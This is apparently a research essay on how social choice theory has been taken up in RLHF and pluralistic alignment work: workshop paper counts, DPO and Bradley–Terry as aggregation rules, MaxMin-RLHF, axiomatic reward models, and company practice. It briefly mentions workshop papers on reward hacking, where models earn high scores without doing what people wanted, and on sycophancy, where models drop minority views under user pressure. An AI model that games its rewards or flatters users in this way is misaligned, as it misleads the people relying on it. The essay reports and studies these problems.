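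The theorist can't answer the first complaint, because no aggregation rule can identify from a set of rankings which ones came from addiction, manipulation or fatigue. If the rankings are bad, even a rule that satisfies every axiom its designer asked for will produce a bad result.

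## How many accepted papers used social choice, and where did they appear later?

Few accepted papers used social choice at the two workshops where they can be counted. The 2025 human-feedback workshop accepted 68 papers, and only two clearly studied how to combine people's preferences or how to get people to report them honestly. At the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment workshop, at least four of about 44 papers did. ICML published no list of papers for the 2024 human-feedback workshop, so its papers can't be counted.

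A paper counts as using social choice here if it proposes or analyses a way of combining several people's preferences, or incentives for reporting them. Merely using such a method isn't enough, because almost every paper that fits a Bradley–Terry model to several annotators' choices would then qualify. Papers that only predict what each person wants don't count either.

### The 2025 human-feedback workshop

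ICML lists 60 posters and eight talks for the workshop, though only seven of the talks have a time slot. Sorted mainly by title, they fall into these groups:

| Theme | Papers | Typical subjects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training methods and their theory | 22 | Learning from noisy labels, training under constraints |
| Collecting feedback and modelling people's choices | 16 | Video games for annotation, feedback hidden in conversations |
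| Personalisation and differences between people | 12 | Adapting to a user from a few examples, cultural expectations |
| Tests of models, and applications | 8 | Legal reasoning about discrimination, diagnosis of rare diseases |
| Reward hacking | 4 | Models that earn high scores without doing what people wanted |
| Safety | 4 | Defences against jailbreaks, content moderation |
| Combining preferences, or incentives for honest reports | 2 | Selective aggregation, payments to annotators |

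Some papers would fit two rows. For example, a talk on uncertainty and diversity in preference data could go under either collecting feedback or personalisation. But no reasonable sorting would make the last row large.

Four of the 22 papers on training methods have direct preference optimization (DPO) in their titles, in full or abbreviated. DPO trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. The ideal trained model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(βr), so engineers can run this backwards and read the score r off the model itself:

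r(a) = (1/β) × log(p(a) / p₀(a)) + a constant

Here p₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer and p is the trained model's. The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. If the starting model gave A and B equally often and β is 1, a trained model that gives A 1.5 times as often as B implies that 60% of people prefer A. DPO adjusts the model to make these implied percentages fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

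The formula for the percentages is still Bradley–Terry, so in the ideal case DPO also ranks answers in the same order as the Borda count. The four papers depend on an aggregation rule, but none of their titles suggests that this is the subject, and the counting rule excludes them.

Two accepted papers clearly used social choice, and four others arguably did. Of the two clear cases, the paper by Kadekodi and colleagues presents a method that leaves options unranked when too many people disagree, and the paper by Manyika and colleagues presents a payment scheme for annotators.

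The strongest of the four is a talk called "Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings". Public leaderboards often rank chatbots by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to many users' votes. If one chatbot beats another by 2,510 votes to 2,490, deleting 21 of the leader's votes, about 0.4% of the total, reverses the order. Researchers in computational social choice study the same question about elections and call it "control by deleting voters". The paper counts on a literal reading of the rule, but there is some doubt because the votes decide which chatbot ranks first, not how any chatbot behaves.

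"Aligned Textual Scoring Rule", another talk, is about incentives, but probably not for reporting preferences. In economics, a scoring rule rewards people for honest predictions. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of rain and earns 1 minus the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with rain as 1 and no rain as 0. An honest forecast of 70% earns 0.79 on average, while a forecast of 100% earns 0.70. This works because the forecast can later be checked against the weather. Developers have no such check on annotators' preferences, which is why Manyika and colleagues had to compare annotators with one another.

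The other two fit the rule less well. "Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding" presents a method for balancing several goals while a language model writes its answer. If each goal stood for a different group of people, the method would be an aggregation rule, but the goals could just as well be helpfulness and brevity. "Full-Stack Alignment", the poster that criticised preferences as too thin, is arguable only because its longer version raises democratic value aggregation as an open question.

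All six papers together make up 9% of the programme, and the two clear cases make up 3%. Several other papers cover related subjects but don't meet the rule. The Community Alignment dataset records disagreement and leaves the combining to its users. "Copilot Arena" collects programmers' choices between pieces of code. "Aggregated Individual Reporting" concerns people's reports about AI systems after release, though its title might suggest social choice. Its first author, Jessica Dai, knew the theory well, having co-written the comparison of elections and RLHF a year earlier, but she brought work on a different subject to this workshop. Heitzig and Holliday, who co-wrote the Full-Stack poster, did much the same.

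The programme doesn't show which papers the organisers rejected. But the 2024 organisers had told reviewers to lean towards acceptance, and if the 2025 team did something similar, there were most likely so few social choice papers because few people submitted any. Theorists could also present their work elsewhere, including at the workshops that Heitzig and his colleagues ran and in the series on social choice and learning algorithms whose call for papers Pivato had forwarded. A count of one workshop's papers therefore measures how much social choice reached its audience, and is a poor guide to how much work on social choice and AI existed.

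### The two 2024 workshops

NeurIPS lists authors but no titles for the 2024 Pluralistic Alignment workshop. There are 42 entries, all with two or more authors. Qiu and Kasirzadeh each wrote a paper for the workshop alone, and neither is on the list, so the page seems to omit single-author papers. That makes at least 44 papers. Fifteen of them, including those two, have titles that are easy to match to their authors:

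| Theme | Papers | Authors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Combining preferences, or incentives for honest reports | 4 | Qiu; Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia; Kadekodi and colleagues; Sun and colleagues |
| Personalisation and differences between people | 5 | Poddar and colleagues; Chen and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues; Lee and colleagues; Vamplew and colleagues |
| Public processes, deliberation and turn-taking | 4 | Konya and colleagues; Ovadya and colleagues; Ashkinaze and colleagues; Klassen and colleagues |
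| General frameworks | 2 | Kasirzadeh; Lu and Van Kleek |

Four out of 44 is 9%, three times the share of clear cases in 2025. The denominator is 44 rather than 15 because the papers that are easiest to identify are not a random sample. The true number is probably a little above four. One untitled entry is by Jared Moore, Yejin Choi and Sydney Levine, who were working that autumn on whether people judge a compromise by adding up everyone's benefits or by multiplying them.

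Two of the 15 are arguable cases. Klassen and colleagues multiplied together how well each of five friends had done over a series of dinners, which is a way of combining preferences, but their main point was about timing. Konya and colleagues scored each statement by its support in the group that liked it least, but they used the score as a step in a public process and didn't study the scoring rule itself.

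The paper by Vamplew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, shows where the line falls. An ordinary reward model gives each answer one number. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate number for each goal, and one version of it learns a whole set of behaviours, each suited to a different trade-off. Suppose three possible replies have these scores for helpfulness and caution:

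| Reply | Helpfulness | Caution | Total if helpfulness has 70% of the weight | Total if caution has 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.69 |

A user who cares mostly about helpfulness gets A, one who cares mostly about caution gets C, and one who weighs them equally gets B. Vamplew and colleagues see this as a natural way to achieve steerable pluralism, since people can set the weights themselves. They describe language model projects that trade off three goals, such as harmlessness, helpfulness and humour, and one that handles 19. The method doesn't count as social choice, because each user chooses separately. If all users had to share one set of weights, someone would need a rule for setting it, and a paper on that rule would count.

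Much less is known about the first human-feedback workshop. ICML's page lists the organisers and the abstract but no papers, although the organisers promised in their call to post accepted papers on the workshop's own website. In *CfP*, an announcement to a machine learning mailing list, Sikchi (2024) directed authors to OpenReview, a site where conferences handle submissions, so a full count would have to start there.

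Two accepted papers are easy to trace. PAL models people as points in a space and makes no collective decision. The paper by Li and colleagues turns a crowd's verdicts into one score by averaging fixed rewards. That is close to range voting, in which voters grade each option and the highest average wins, so the paper arguably counts as social choice. Two papers are too few to estimate what share of accepted papers used social choice, and nothing suggests they are typical.

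| Workshop | Papers accepted | Papers checked | Clear cases | Arguable cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human feedback, July 2024 | Unknown | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Pluralistic Alignment, December 2024 | At least 44 | 15 | 4 | 2 |
| Human feedback, July 2025 | 68 | 68 | 2 | 4 |

Kadekodi and colleagues appear in two rows, so the six clear cases are five different papers.

A count based on online indexes would differ. ML Anthology, which catalogues machine learning papers, lists PAL under the NeurIPS workshop on adaptive foundation models, while NeurIPS also lists it as a poster at Pluralistic Alignment. Both listings are correct, as the project page of Chen and colleagues lists seven workshops where PAL was presented in 2024, two at ICML and five at NeurIPS. Presenting at one more workshop takes authors little extra work, so a paper's appearance at Pluralistic Alignment is only weak evidence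 that its authors saw themselves as part of that community.

### People who wrote for both series

Judging by author names, 21 people wrote papers for both the 2024 pluralism workshop and the 2025 human-feedback workshop. They include Milli and Revel, who worked on the Community Alignment dataset, and Jaques and two of her co-authors. Six were on the team that wrote the 2025 paper on balancing several goals. The 21 contributed to nine of the 68 papers in 2025, or 13%.

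Three of the six 2025 papers that clearly or arguably used social choice had an author from the pluralism workshop, compared with six of the other 62. The three were "Selective Preference Aggregation", "Full-Stack Alignment" and "Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding". With numbers this small the gap could be chance, but it may suggest that interest in combining preferences came partly from people working on pluralism.

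### Where the papers went

Because both series accepted work that authors had sent elsewhere, some of the papers had passed full review before the workshop began.

| Paper | Workshop | Main conference or journal | Accepted there before the workshop? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Variational preference learning | Pluralistic Alignment 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Yes |
| Training on many system messages | Pluralistic Alignment 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Yes |
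| *Policy Aggregation* | Pluralistic Alignment 2024 | NeurIPS 2024 | Yes |
| PAL | Both 2024 workshops | ICLR 2025 | No |
| *Diverging Preferences* | Pluralistic Alignment 2024 | ICML 2025 | No |
| Mechanism design for fine-tuning | Pluralistic Alignment 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 | No |
| *Representative Social Choice* | Pluralistic Alignment 2024 | *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* | No |

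The first three papers reached a second audience at the workshop in the same week. One of them, *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2024), describes Janus, a model trained on a wide range of system messages so that it would learn to follow unfamiliar preferences. A system message is a standing instruction that a model receives before the conversation starts. Janus also unexpectedly scored higher than Llama 3 8B Instruct on three tests of general helpfulness, by 4.0, 0.1 and 3.0 percentage points, though the 0.1-point difference is effectively a tie. Whoever writes the system message decides what the model should value, as does whoever sets the weights in multi-objective learning.

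At least seven of the 15 identified papers reached a main conference or a journal, which is a good record for a venue with light review. The share for the whole workshop is probably lower, since papers that succeed later are easier to identify. The share was higher for social choice, where three of the four papers from the pluralism workshop that clearly used it passed full review. The fourth, by Kadekodi and colleagues, was presented again at the human-feedback workshop seven months later.

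It is hard to say whether the workshop helped any of these papers. It can't have helped *Policy Aggregation* get into NeurIPS, since reviewers had already accepted it. The paper by Sun's team did change a good deal between its two versions. The workshop abstract already has the main results on misreporting and payments. The NeurIPS 2025 version has a sixth author, Chu Xu, and its abstract adds the conditions that any payment ensuring honesty must meet, a proof that honesty stays nearly optimal when the company measures rewards imperfectly, and experiments with real language models. Ten months of further work would account for these changes with or without comments from a workshop audience.

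Qiu's paper changed faster. NeurIPS still has a page for it under an earlier title, *Towards Representative Social Choice Using Statistical Learning Theory*, where the abstract includes "Arrow-like impossibility results and conjectures". By the time of the contributed talk in Vancouver, the paper had its present title and the conjectures had become theorems. In the final workshop abstract, Qiu reports proving the impossibility theorems with new combinatorial tools. The deadline may therefore have improved the paper more than the discussion did.

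## Has alignment research outside the workshops taken up social choice?

Academic researchers outside the workshops have taken up social choice seriously since 2024. They have published on it at main conferences, covered it in a textbook and built reward models around its axioms. There is much less evidence that the companies training the leading models have changed how they combine people's preferences. Surveys of pluralistic alignment discuss aggregation only briefly.

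### A reward model can overrule everyone

Ge, Halpern and colleagues did the most developed work of this kind in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, published in the main programme of NeurIPS 2024. They assumed that a reward model scores an answer by adding up its features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. Many reward models work roughly like this, with a language model turning the answer into a long list of numbers and a simple final layer turning the list into one score.

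A reward model that can give any answer any score ranks answers as the Borda count does, and Borda never reverses a unanimous preference. A weighted sum is less flexible, because changing one weight moves the scores of many answers at once. The team asked whether the fit still satisfies two axioms:

- Pareto efficiency: if everyone ranks x above y, the model does too.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some choice of weights gives a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, the model returns that ranking.

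The Bradley–Terry fit fails both. An example adapted from their proof has 100 people and six answers, which differ in how many technical terms and worked examples they contain. Sixty people value each technical term at 1 point and each worked example at 3. The other forty value each technical term at −1 and each worked example at 0.

| Answer | Technical terms | Examples | Score for each of the 60 | Score for each of the 40 | Fitted model's score |
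| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 42 | 20 | 102 | −42 | 0.56 |
| A2 | 40 | 20 | 100 | −40 | 0.53 |
| B | 22 | 20 | 82 | −22 | 0.33 |
| B2 | 20 | 20 | 80 | −20 | 0.31 |
| C | 2 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0.022 |
| C2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.005 |

Everyone prefers C2 to C. The sixty value one example more than two technical terms, and the forty prefer fewer terms. Yet the fitted model ranks C above C2. It has only two weights, and fitting sets them mainly to reproduce the 60–40 split on the other 14 pairs, most of which differ by many technical terms. This mistake barely worsens the fit.

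The team proved that the same failure can happen with any of the usual training penalties, even if every annotator ranks every answer and all pairs count equally. The proof doesn't show that such cases are common, and the model's mistake in the example is a score gap of less than 0.02. Later work suggests the problem also occurs outside constructed examples. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a training method that breaks the two axioms less often than a linear Bradley–Terry model on both synthetic and real preference data. The method needs a faster approximation before it can handle large numbers of answers.

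### The replacement rule

Ge's team first tried penalising a model for disagreeing with the majority on a pair instead of with each person. This guarantees majority consistency but not Pareto efficiency. They proved that no rule based only on which side has the majority can guarantee Pareto efficiency in this setting. Such a rule treats a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one, so when no weights reproduce every majority preference, it may violate one that everybody shares.

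Their own rule, leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality, keeps track of unanimity separately:

1. Find every pair of answers on which all annotators agree, and allow only weights that respect those preferences.
2. Give each answer a point for every other answer it beats by majority. This is its Copeland score.
3. Put first the answer with the highest score that some allowed weights can rank first.
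4. Keep that choice fixed, fill second place in the same way, and continue down the list.

In the example, A gets five points, A2 four, and so on down to C2 with one and C with none. Weights of 1 and 3 produce this order, so the rule returns it, with C2 above C. The rule runs reasonably fast because each check is a small linear optimisation problem. An answer that most people rank first always comes first, and moving the winner up in somebody's ranking never makes it lose.

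The rule sets the order of the answers, but engineers would still have to decide how far apart their scores should be. Weights of 10 and 30 give the same order as 1 and 3, but reinforcement learning would push the language model ten times as hard. One careless annotator who picks C would also break the unanimity and remove the protection for C2. In this example the collective ranking is the ranking of the sixty, so the other forty have no influence except on the pair where everyone agrees.

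Ge and colleagues stressed that their results were theoretical and that they weren't trying to outperform existing methods. They also found that familiar voting rules behave differently when the output has to be a weighted sum. For example, the Kemeny rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements, respects unanimity in ordinary elections but not under this constraint.

Some machine learning researchers have arrived at a voting rule without starting from social choice theory. In 2024 Munos and colleagues published Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a model whose answers no rival model would beat more than half the time. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* later connected this line of work to maximal lotteries, a voting rule that Peter Fishburn described in 1984. If 60 people rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A, the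 rule always chooses A. If majority preferences among the three form a cycle, the rule chooses at random, and each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. The probabilities are equal only when all three margins are equal.

### Serving the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF*, by Chakraborty and colleagues, appeared in the main programme of ICML 2024 and took its objective directly from social choice theory. It follows the egalitarian rule, which judges a society by how well its worst-off member does. The ideal model maximises the lowest average reward of any group, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

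Annotators aren't labelled by group, so the method has to infer the groups. It starts with several reward models, assigns each person to the one that best predicts their choices, refits each model to the people assigned to it, and repeats. In the experiments, every user was in the right group after the fourth round. The language model is then trained in small steps, each of which improves it for the group that is doing worst at that point.

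Suppose one group values long replies at 1 and short ones at 0, and another values them at 0 and 0.5. A system that maximises the total always writes long replies. The max-min system writes them a third of the time, so each group averages 0.33. *MPO* (2025) relates this objective to ordinary weighted sums. In effect, the max-min rule sums the groups' rewards using the least favourable weights, here one third for the group that likes long replies and two thirds for the other.

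The Bradley–Terry formula's predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 1 to both of the first group's scores changes no predicted choice. But that group then never looks worst off, and the system writes only short replies. Engineers therefore have to choose a zero point for each group, such as the score of the starting model's typical answer, and that choice helps determine who counts as badly off.

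The team also proved what they call an impossibility result. If engineers fit one reward model to everyone, a group's outcome falls short of what a model made for that group would deliver by at least a certain amount. This minimum shortfall grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the data shrinks. The result is useful as a statement about minorities, but "impossibility" is a strong word for it, because no single model, including a max-min model, can be ideal for two groups that want different things.

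In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, 80% of simulated users wanted positive text and 20% wanted short text. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long-winded text, while MaxMin-RLHF produced text that was both positive and short. The experiment shows that MaxMin-RLHF can take a minority's preference into account, but it doesn't test how the method handles conflicting preferences, since text can be both positive and short.

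The larger experiments used a model with seven billion parameters and pairs of user groups that GPT-4 simulated. When the groups were equally large, a single reward model predicted 67% of one group's choices and 70% of the other's. When one group was ten times as large, it predicted 72% of the majority's choices and 42% of the minority's, which is worse than guessing. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's. Each cell gives the rate for the first group and then for the second, which is the minority in the last column.

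| Pair of groups | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, ten to one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P1 | 57.5% / 60.0% | 56.0% / 52.0% | 55.1% / 45.1% |
| P2 | 54.5% / 56.0% | 53.7% / 54.0% | 54.0% / 46.0% |
| P3 | 57.8% / 55.6% | 55.9% / 52.6% | 56.0% / 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF did better in every comparison. Most of its gains over a single reward model fitted to equal groups were between one and three points, on a test with 50 prompts. The large gains were over models trained on lopsided data, but the paper gives only one MaxMin result per pair of groups, apparently from training on equal groups. Training both methods on the same lopsided data would have been more informative. GPT-4 simulated the annotators and also judged the results, so real minorities weren't involved at any stage.

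### Textbooks and reviews

Social choice has some standing in alignment research, since it is taught to newcomers. Stanford's textbook on machine learning from human preferences has a full chapter on aggregation, designed for four 50-minute lectures and a discussion session. It covers Arrow's theorem, the median as a rule that discourages lying, auctions, and paying annotators for agreement.

The chapter's most useful result for engineers is about DPO, which doesn't use a separate reward model. If the pairs that people compare come from the starting model, DPO ranks each answer by how often it would beat a random answer from that model. The ranking can therefore change with the starting model even when people's preferences stay the same. In the example with 60 people who rank A, B, C and 40 who rank B, C, A, DPO puts B first if C makes up more than a fifth of the starting model's answers,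 and A first if C makes up less.

The chapter is right that DPO raises an answer's probability more when its Borda score is higher, but it overstates the match by describing the increase as proportional to the score. When the starting model gives all three answers equally often, B's score is about 12% higher than A's, but at the ordinary training strength DPO makes B about 1.4 times as likely as A.

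The chapter also covers two topics that machine learning researchers rarely discuss in connection with voting. One is "nosy" preferences, which concern what other people receive. Classical theory mostly sets these aside, but they are common in content moderation, where someone may want nobody to get instructions for a bomb. The other is Community Notes, a system for adding context to social media posts. It estimates how much of a note's support comes from people who share its politics, and publishes the note only if enough support remains after subtracting that. A note that everyone likes moderately can then beat one that 60% of people love and 40% reject. A company uses this explicit aggregation rule on a large scale, although to select notes rather than a chatbot's answers.

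An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, review research that trains neural networks to act as voting rules or auctions. They list 18 open problems and describe RLHF as social choice that engineers carry out without acknowledging it. In their view, a loss function, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is already an aggregation rule, so axioms can be built into the loss or the network's structure. For instance, a network that treats its inputs as an unordered set can't favour a particular voter.

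A common technique in this research is to measure regret, the most that anyone could gain by lying, and train the network to keep it low. In Sun's example, two departments share a writing assistant. Without payments, the legal department raised its value from 0.63 to 0.94 by misreporting, so its regret was at least 0.31. Measuring regret requires searching for the best lie, and if the search is poor, the network looks resistant to lying when it isn't. An and Du warn that constraints of this kind may fail silently.

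The review shows that a research community exists, but not that alignment researchers in general have joined it. A better test of uptake is whether researchers deliberately choose a rule for combining people's preferences. Counting every system that learns from comparisons would include work by researchers who had never heard of social choice.

### Judging a method by whom it helps

Wojtowicz and colleagues wrote in 2026 that RLHF "largely sidesteps" the question of how to combine conflicting preferences, and that it remains unclear what should replace RLHF. Procaccia co-wrote both this paper and the 2024 paper on axioms, so this is a fairly candid assessment of what two years of work had settled.

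They propose comparing methods by how each one affects each person. They consider a system that repeatedly chooses between two answers, and they measure a person's welfare relative to a coin flip. They describe a trained model by its "impact", a list of numbers that records which features of the answers it delivers more often than a coin flip would. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of those numbers. Any blend of two achievable impacts is also achievable, so finding the best one, even under added conditions, is a standard optimisation problem.

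The simplest case has one decision. Suppose 60 people want one answer, 40 want the other, and each person gains 1 point from getting their way.

| Method | How often the majority's answer appears | Welfare of each majority member | Welfare of each minority member | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest total | 100% | +0.50 | −0.50 | +10 |
| Nobody may fall below −0.25 | 75% | +0.25 | −0.25 | +5 |
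| Follow a random annotator each time | 60% | +0.10 | −0.10 | +2 |
| Nobody may do worse than a coin flip | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A limit on harm gives extra weight to the people it protects. In the second row, the system behaves as if each minority member counted 1.5 times. In the last row, two groups want exactly opposite things, and under a strict limit the system can do no better than tossing a coin.

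Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's comparisons, has on average the same effect on people's welfare as picking a random annotator for each question and following that person's choice. It therefore belongs in the third row. The result holds if people's preferences are weighted sums of features and the training questions resemble those the system meets in use. If honest annotators also always choose the answer they prefer, nobody gains by lying.

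This result is more favourable to RLHF than the earlier ones because the proofs measure different things. The 21 people who lied in the Borda count gained because a small change in the totals decided the winner, whereas here a small change in the reports changes the model's behaviour only slightly. Commercial training can undo this stability. When training follows the rewards strongly (β = 10), a 60–40 split leads the model to give the majority's answer 98% of the time, close to the result in the first row. The version of unanimity used here is also weak. It applies only if everyone has the same preferences about everything, so it doesn't rule out the mistake over C and C2.

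The methods were tested on 2,387 annotators from the Community Alignment dataset. Some people fared worse than under a coin flip with the highest-total method, with pooled RLHF, and with a lottery that picks one person and follows their wishes. A limit on harm protected these people but lowered the average, and a small number of people accounted for most of the drop. In the data on kidney allocation and food donations, people mostly agreed on the direction and differed in how strongly they felt, so there was less conflict to resolve.

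The approach depends on knowing which features people care about. For chatbot answers, the team first had to reduce each reply to 15 features. The approach gives developers a clear way to compare rules, but someone still has to decide how much harm to the minority is acceptable.

### What companies do

Most of the evidence on company practice comes from people outside the companies. Wojtowicz and colleagues call pooled RLHF the standard approach for leading models, but the source they cite for this is from 2022. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that practice might not change because companies optimise for scale, consistency and ease of use, which all favour one coherent pattern of answers. On this account, feedback could in principle preserve disagreement, but companies will smooth it out unless they make an explicit institutional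 commitment not to. This argument about incentives is plausible, but it is not based on observation from inside a company.

Some companies have asked the public for input, usually as written rules. In their survey, Shetty and colleagues describe Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as an extension of RLHF that shifts some responsibility for a model's behaviour away from developers. Anthropic edited the public's principles before using them, so its editors, rather than a voting rule, determined the final text. The survey also covers a 15-week study of workshops at an AI company, where participants drafted policies for a language model and tested them. Supporters of this process value it for bringing contrasting opinions into the discussion.

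Written rules and deliberation deal with disagreement before training begins, but they don't settle how a reward model should combine comparisons or what a model should do when two principles conflict. Conitzer and colleagues had suggested handling such conflicts by treating each principle as a voter. Companies may well combine preferences in ways they don't publish, so the lack of a public rule is only weak evidence that they have none.

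### How much of pluralistic alignment is aggregation?

Two surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how researchers divide their effort. One, by Shetty and colleagues, sorts methods by the roadmap's three kinds of pluralism. Of the 64 entries in its chart, 32 are ways to steer a model towards a particular culture, personality or user, 18 aim to match a population's distribution of answers, nine aim to cover all reasonable answers, and five attempt all three.

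The chart has no category for aggregation rules. Shetty and colleagues group MaxMin-RLHF with the Overton methods, which is an odd fit because a model that serves its worst-off group need not present a range of views. They also cite Conitzer's group, but to support the claim that people's values differ.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) examined 70 works available by 14 October 2026. They looked closely at 29 papers that name both a kind of pluralism and a real population to compare with. Of these, 18 pursue distributional pluralism, 16 steerable pluralism and four Overton pluralism, with some pursuing more than one.

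In their appendix, they code about five of the 70 works (7%) as mainly about social choice, consensus or combining preferences. That is close to the share of workshop papers that clearly used social choice, which was 9% in 2024 and 3% in 2025. One of the five is by Rachel Freedman, who co-wrote the position paper with Conitzer, and another comes from the 2026 Pluralistic Alignment workshop. At least 34 of the 70 works list steerable pluralism among their aims.

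The 7% is probably too low for the field. Wu and Bodhwani searched for phrases such as "pluralistic alignment" and "heterogeneous preferences", but not for "social choice" or "voting". MaxMin-RLHF isn't among their 70 papers, although they discuss it. They also classify a 2025 paper by Halpern, Procaccia and two colleagues as distributional, because it builds a set of reward models whose disagreements match those of the population. Voting theorists would consider that paper part of their own field. Even if the true share were three times as high, steering would still be the larger subject.

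Without dismissing aggregation, Wu and Bodhwani argue that learning what people believe is different from deciding how a system should act on it, and they ask researchers to state which of the two they are doing. They also rediscover the problem of clones, since splitting one perspective into two increases its influence when a system gives every perspective equal weight. Developers need different weights depending on whether they want to estimate public opinion, give neglected views more room or help the worst-served group, and they can't learn from a survey which goal to pursue.

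### Are there preferences to combine?

Some researchers think the debate over aggregation skips an earlier question about what annotations measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) identifies three assumptions behind the usual pipeline: each person has a preference about an answer, the annotation task captures it, and combining people's choices recovers the true signal when they disagree. The paper accepts that these sometimes hold, but it places annotations on a spectrum from stable preferences, through weak ones that the task helps to create, to clicks with no preference behind them. It argues that researchers should find out where an annotation falls on this spectrum before asking how to combine it with others.

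The order can matter a great deal. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators choose answer A and 40 choose B. If 40 of the 60 had no view and picked the longer answer, the people with real preferences favour B by 40 to 20. Majority rule, the Borda count and max-min training would all start from the wrong numbers. The Stanford chapter describes a similar difficulty, the inversion problem. Someone may eat crisps whenever there are some in the cupboard and still wish they didn't, and a doctor's decisions late in the day may reflect tiredness more than judgement.

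*Hidden Consensus* (2026) makes a related point about questions with several acceptable answers. If everyone would be happy with either of two answers, a forced comparison may still produce a 60–40 split, and the reward model would learn a conflict that doesn't exist. Approval voting, a social choice method in which people mark every answer they find acceptable, could fix this because it would show 100% support for both.

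A social choice theorist could reasonably reply to the wider objection that deciding a response carries no real preference gives that person zero weight on that question, which is already a decision about aggregation. If developers discarded annotators whose choices change from day to day, people with mixed feelings about a moral question would lose influence to people with fixed views. The choice of filter therefore needs the same scrutiny as the choice of voting rule. Zhang and colleagues traced most of the disagreements they analyzed to identifiable differences in taste or interpretation, which also gives some reason for optimism about the data. But their evidence covers only pairs on which somebody felt strongly, so it is little help in judging the half-hearted choices that worry the critics most.

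The two tasks can proceed together. Developers could ask annotators the same question twice, or ask how confident they are, and then check whether counting only the stable answers changes the winner. If it doesn't, the measurement problem is harmless in that case.

*From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* argues that aggregation is necessary but incomplete, because RLHF also teaches models to agree with whoever is talking to them. A developer might combine everybody's preferences perfectly and still produce a chatbot that abandons a minority view as soon as a user pushes back. No voting rule can prevent this, because it happens after preferences have been combined. Tests of two leading models under pressure gave some support to this worry.

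### What the main-conference papers owe to the workshops

The workshops did not influence the two main-conference papers from 2024. Ge's team worked on theirs from September 2023 to May 2024, before the first human-feedback workshop in July. Procaccia was already a co-author when he spoke at that workshop. Chakraborty and colleagues made MaxMin-RLHF public in February 2024, and none of its eight authors organised a workshop, gave an invited talk or sat on a panel.

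In 2024, ideas moved mainly from these papers into the workshops. The paper Qiu presented at the Pluralistic Alignment workshop cites both the paper on axioms and the position paper by Conitzer's group.

Some ideas have since moved from the workshops into outside research. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* cites Qiu. Wojtowicz and colleagues cite two papers from the 2024 pluralism workshop, Sun's on payments and Poddar's on learning from individual users. They also build on Kleine Buening's research on strategic annotators and tested their methods on the Community Alignment data, the subject of a talk at the 2025 human-feedback workshop. We can't tell from these citations whether anyone discovered the work at the workshops, because all of it was also available elsewhere and Procaccia had taken part in both series.
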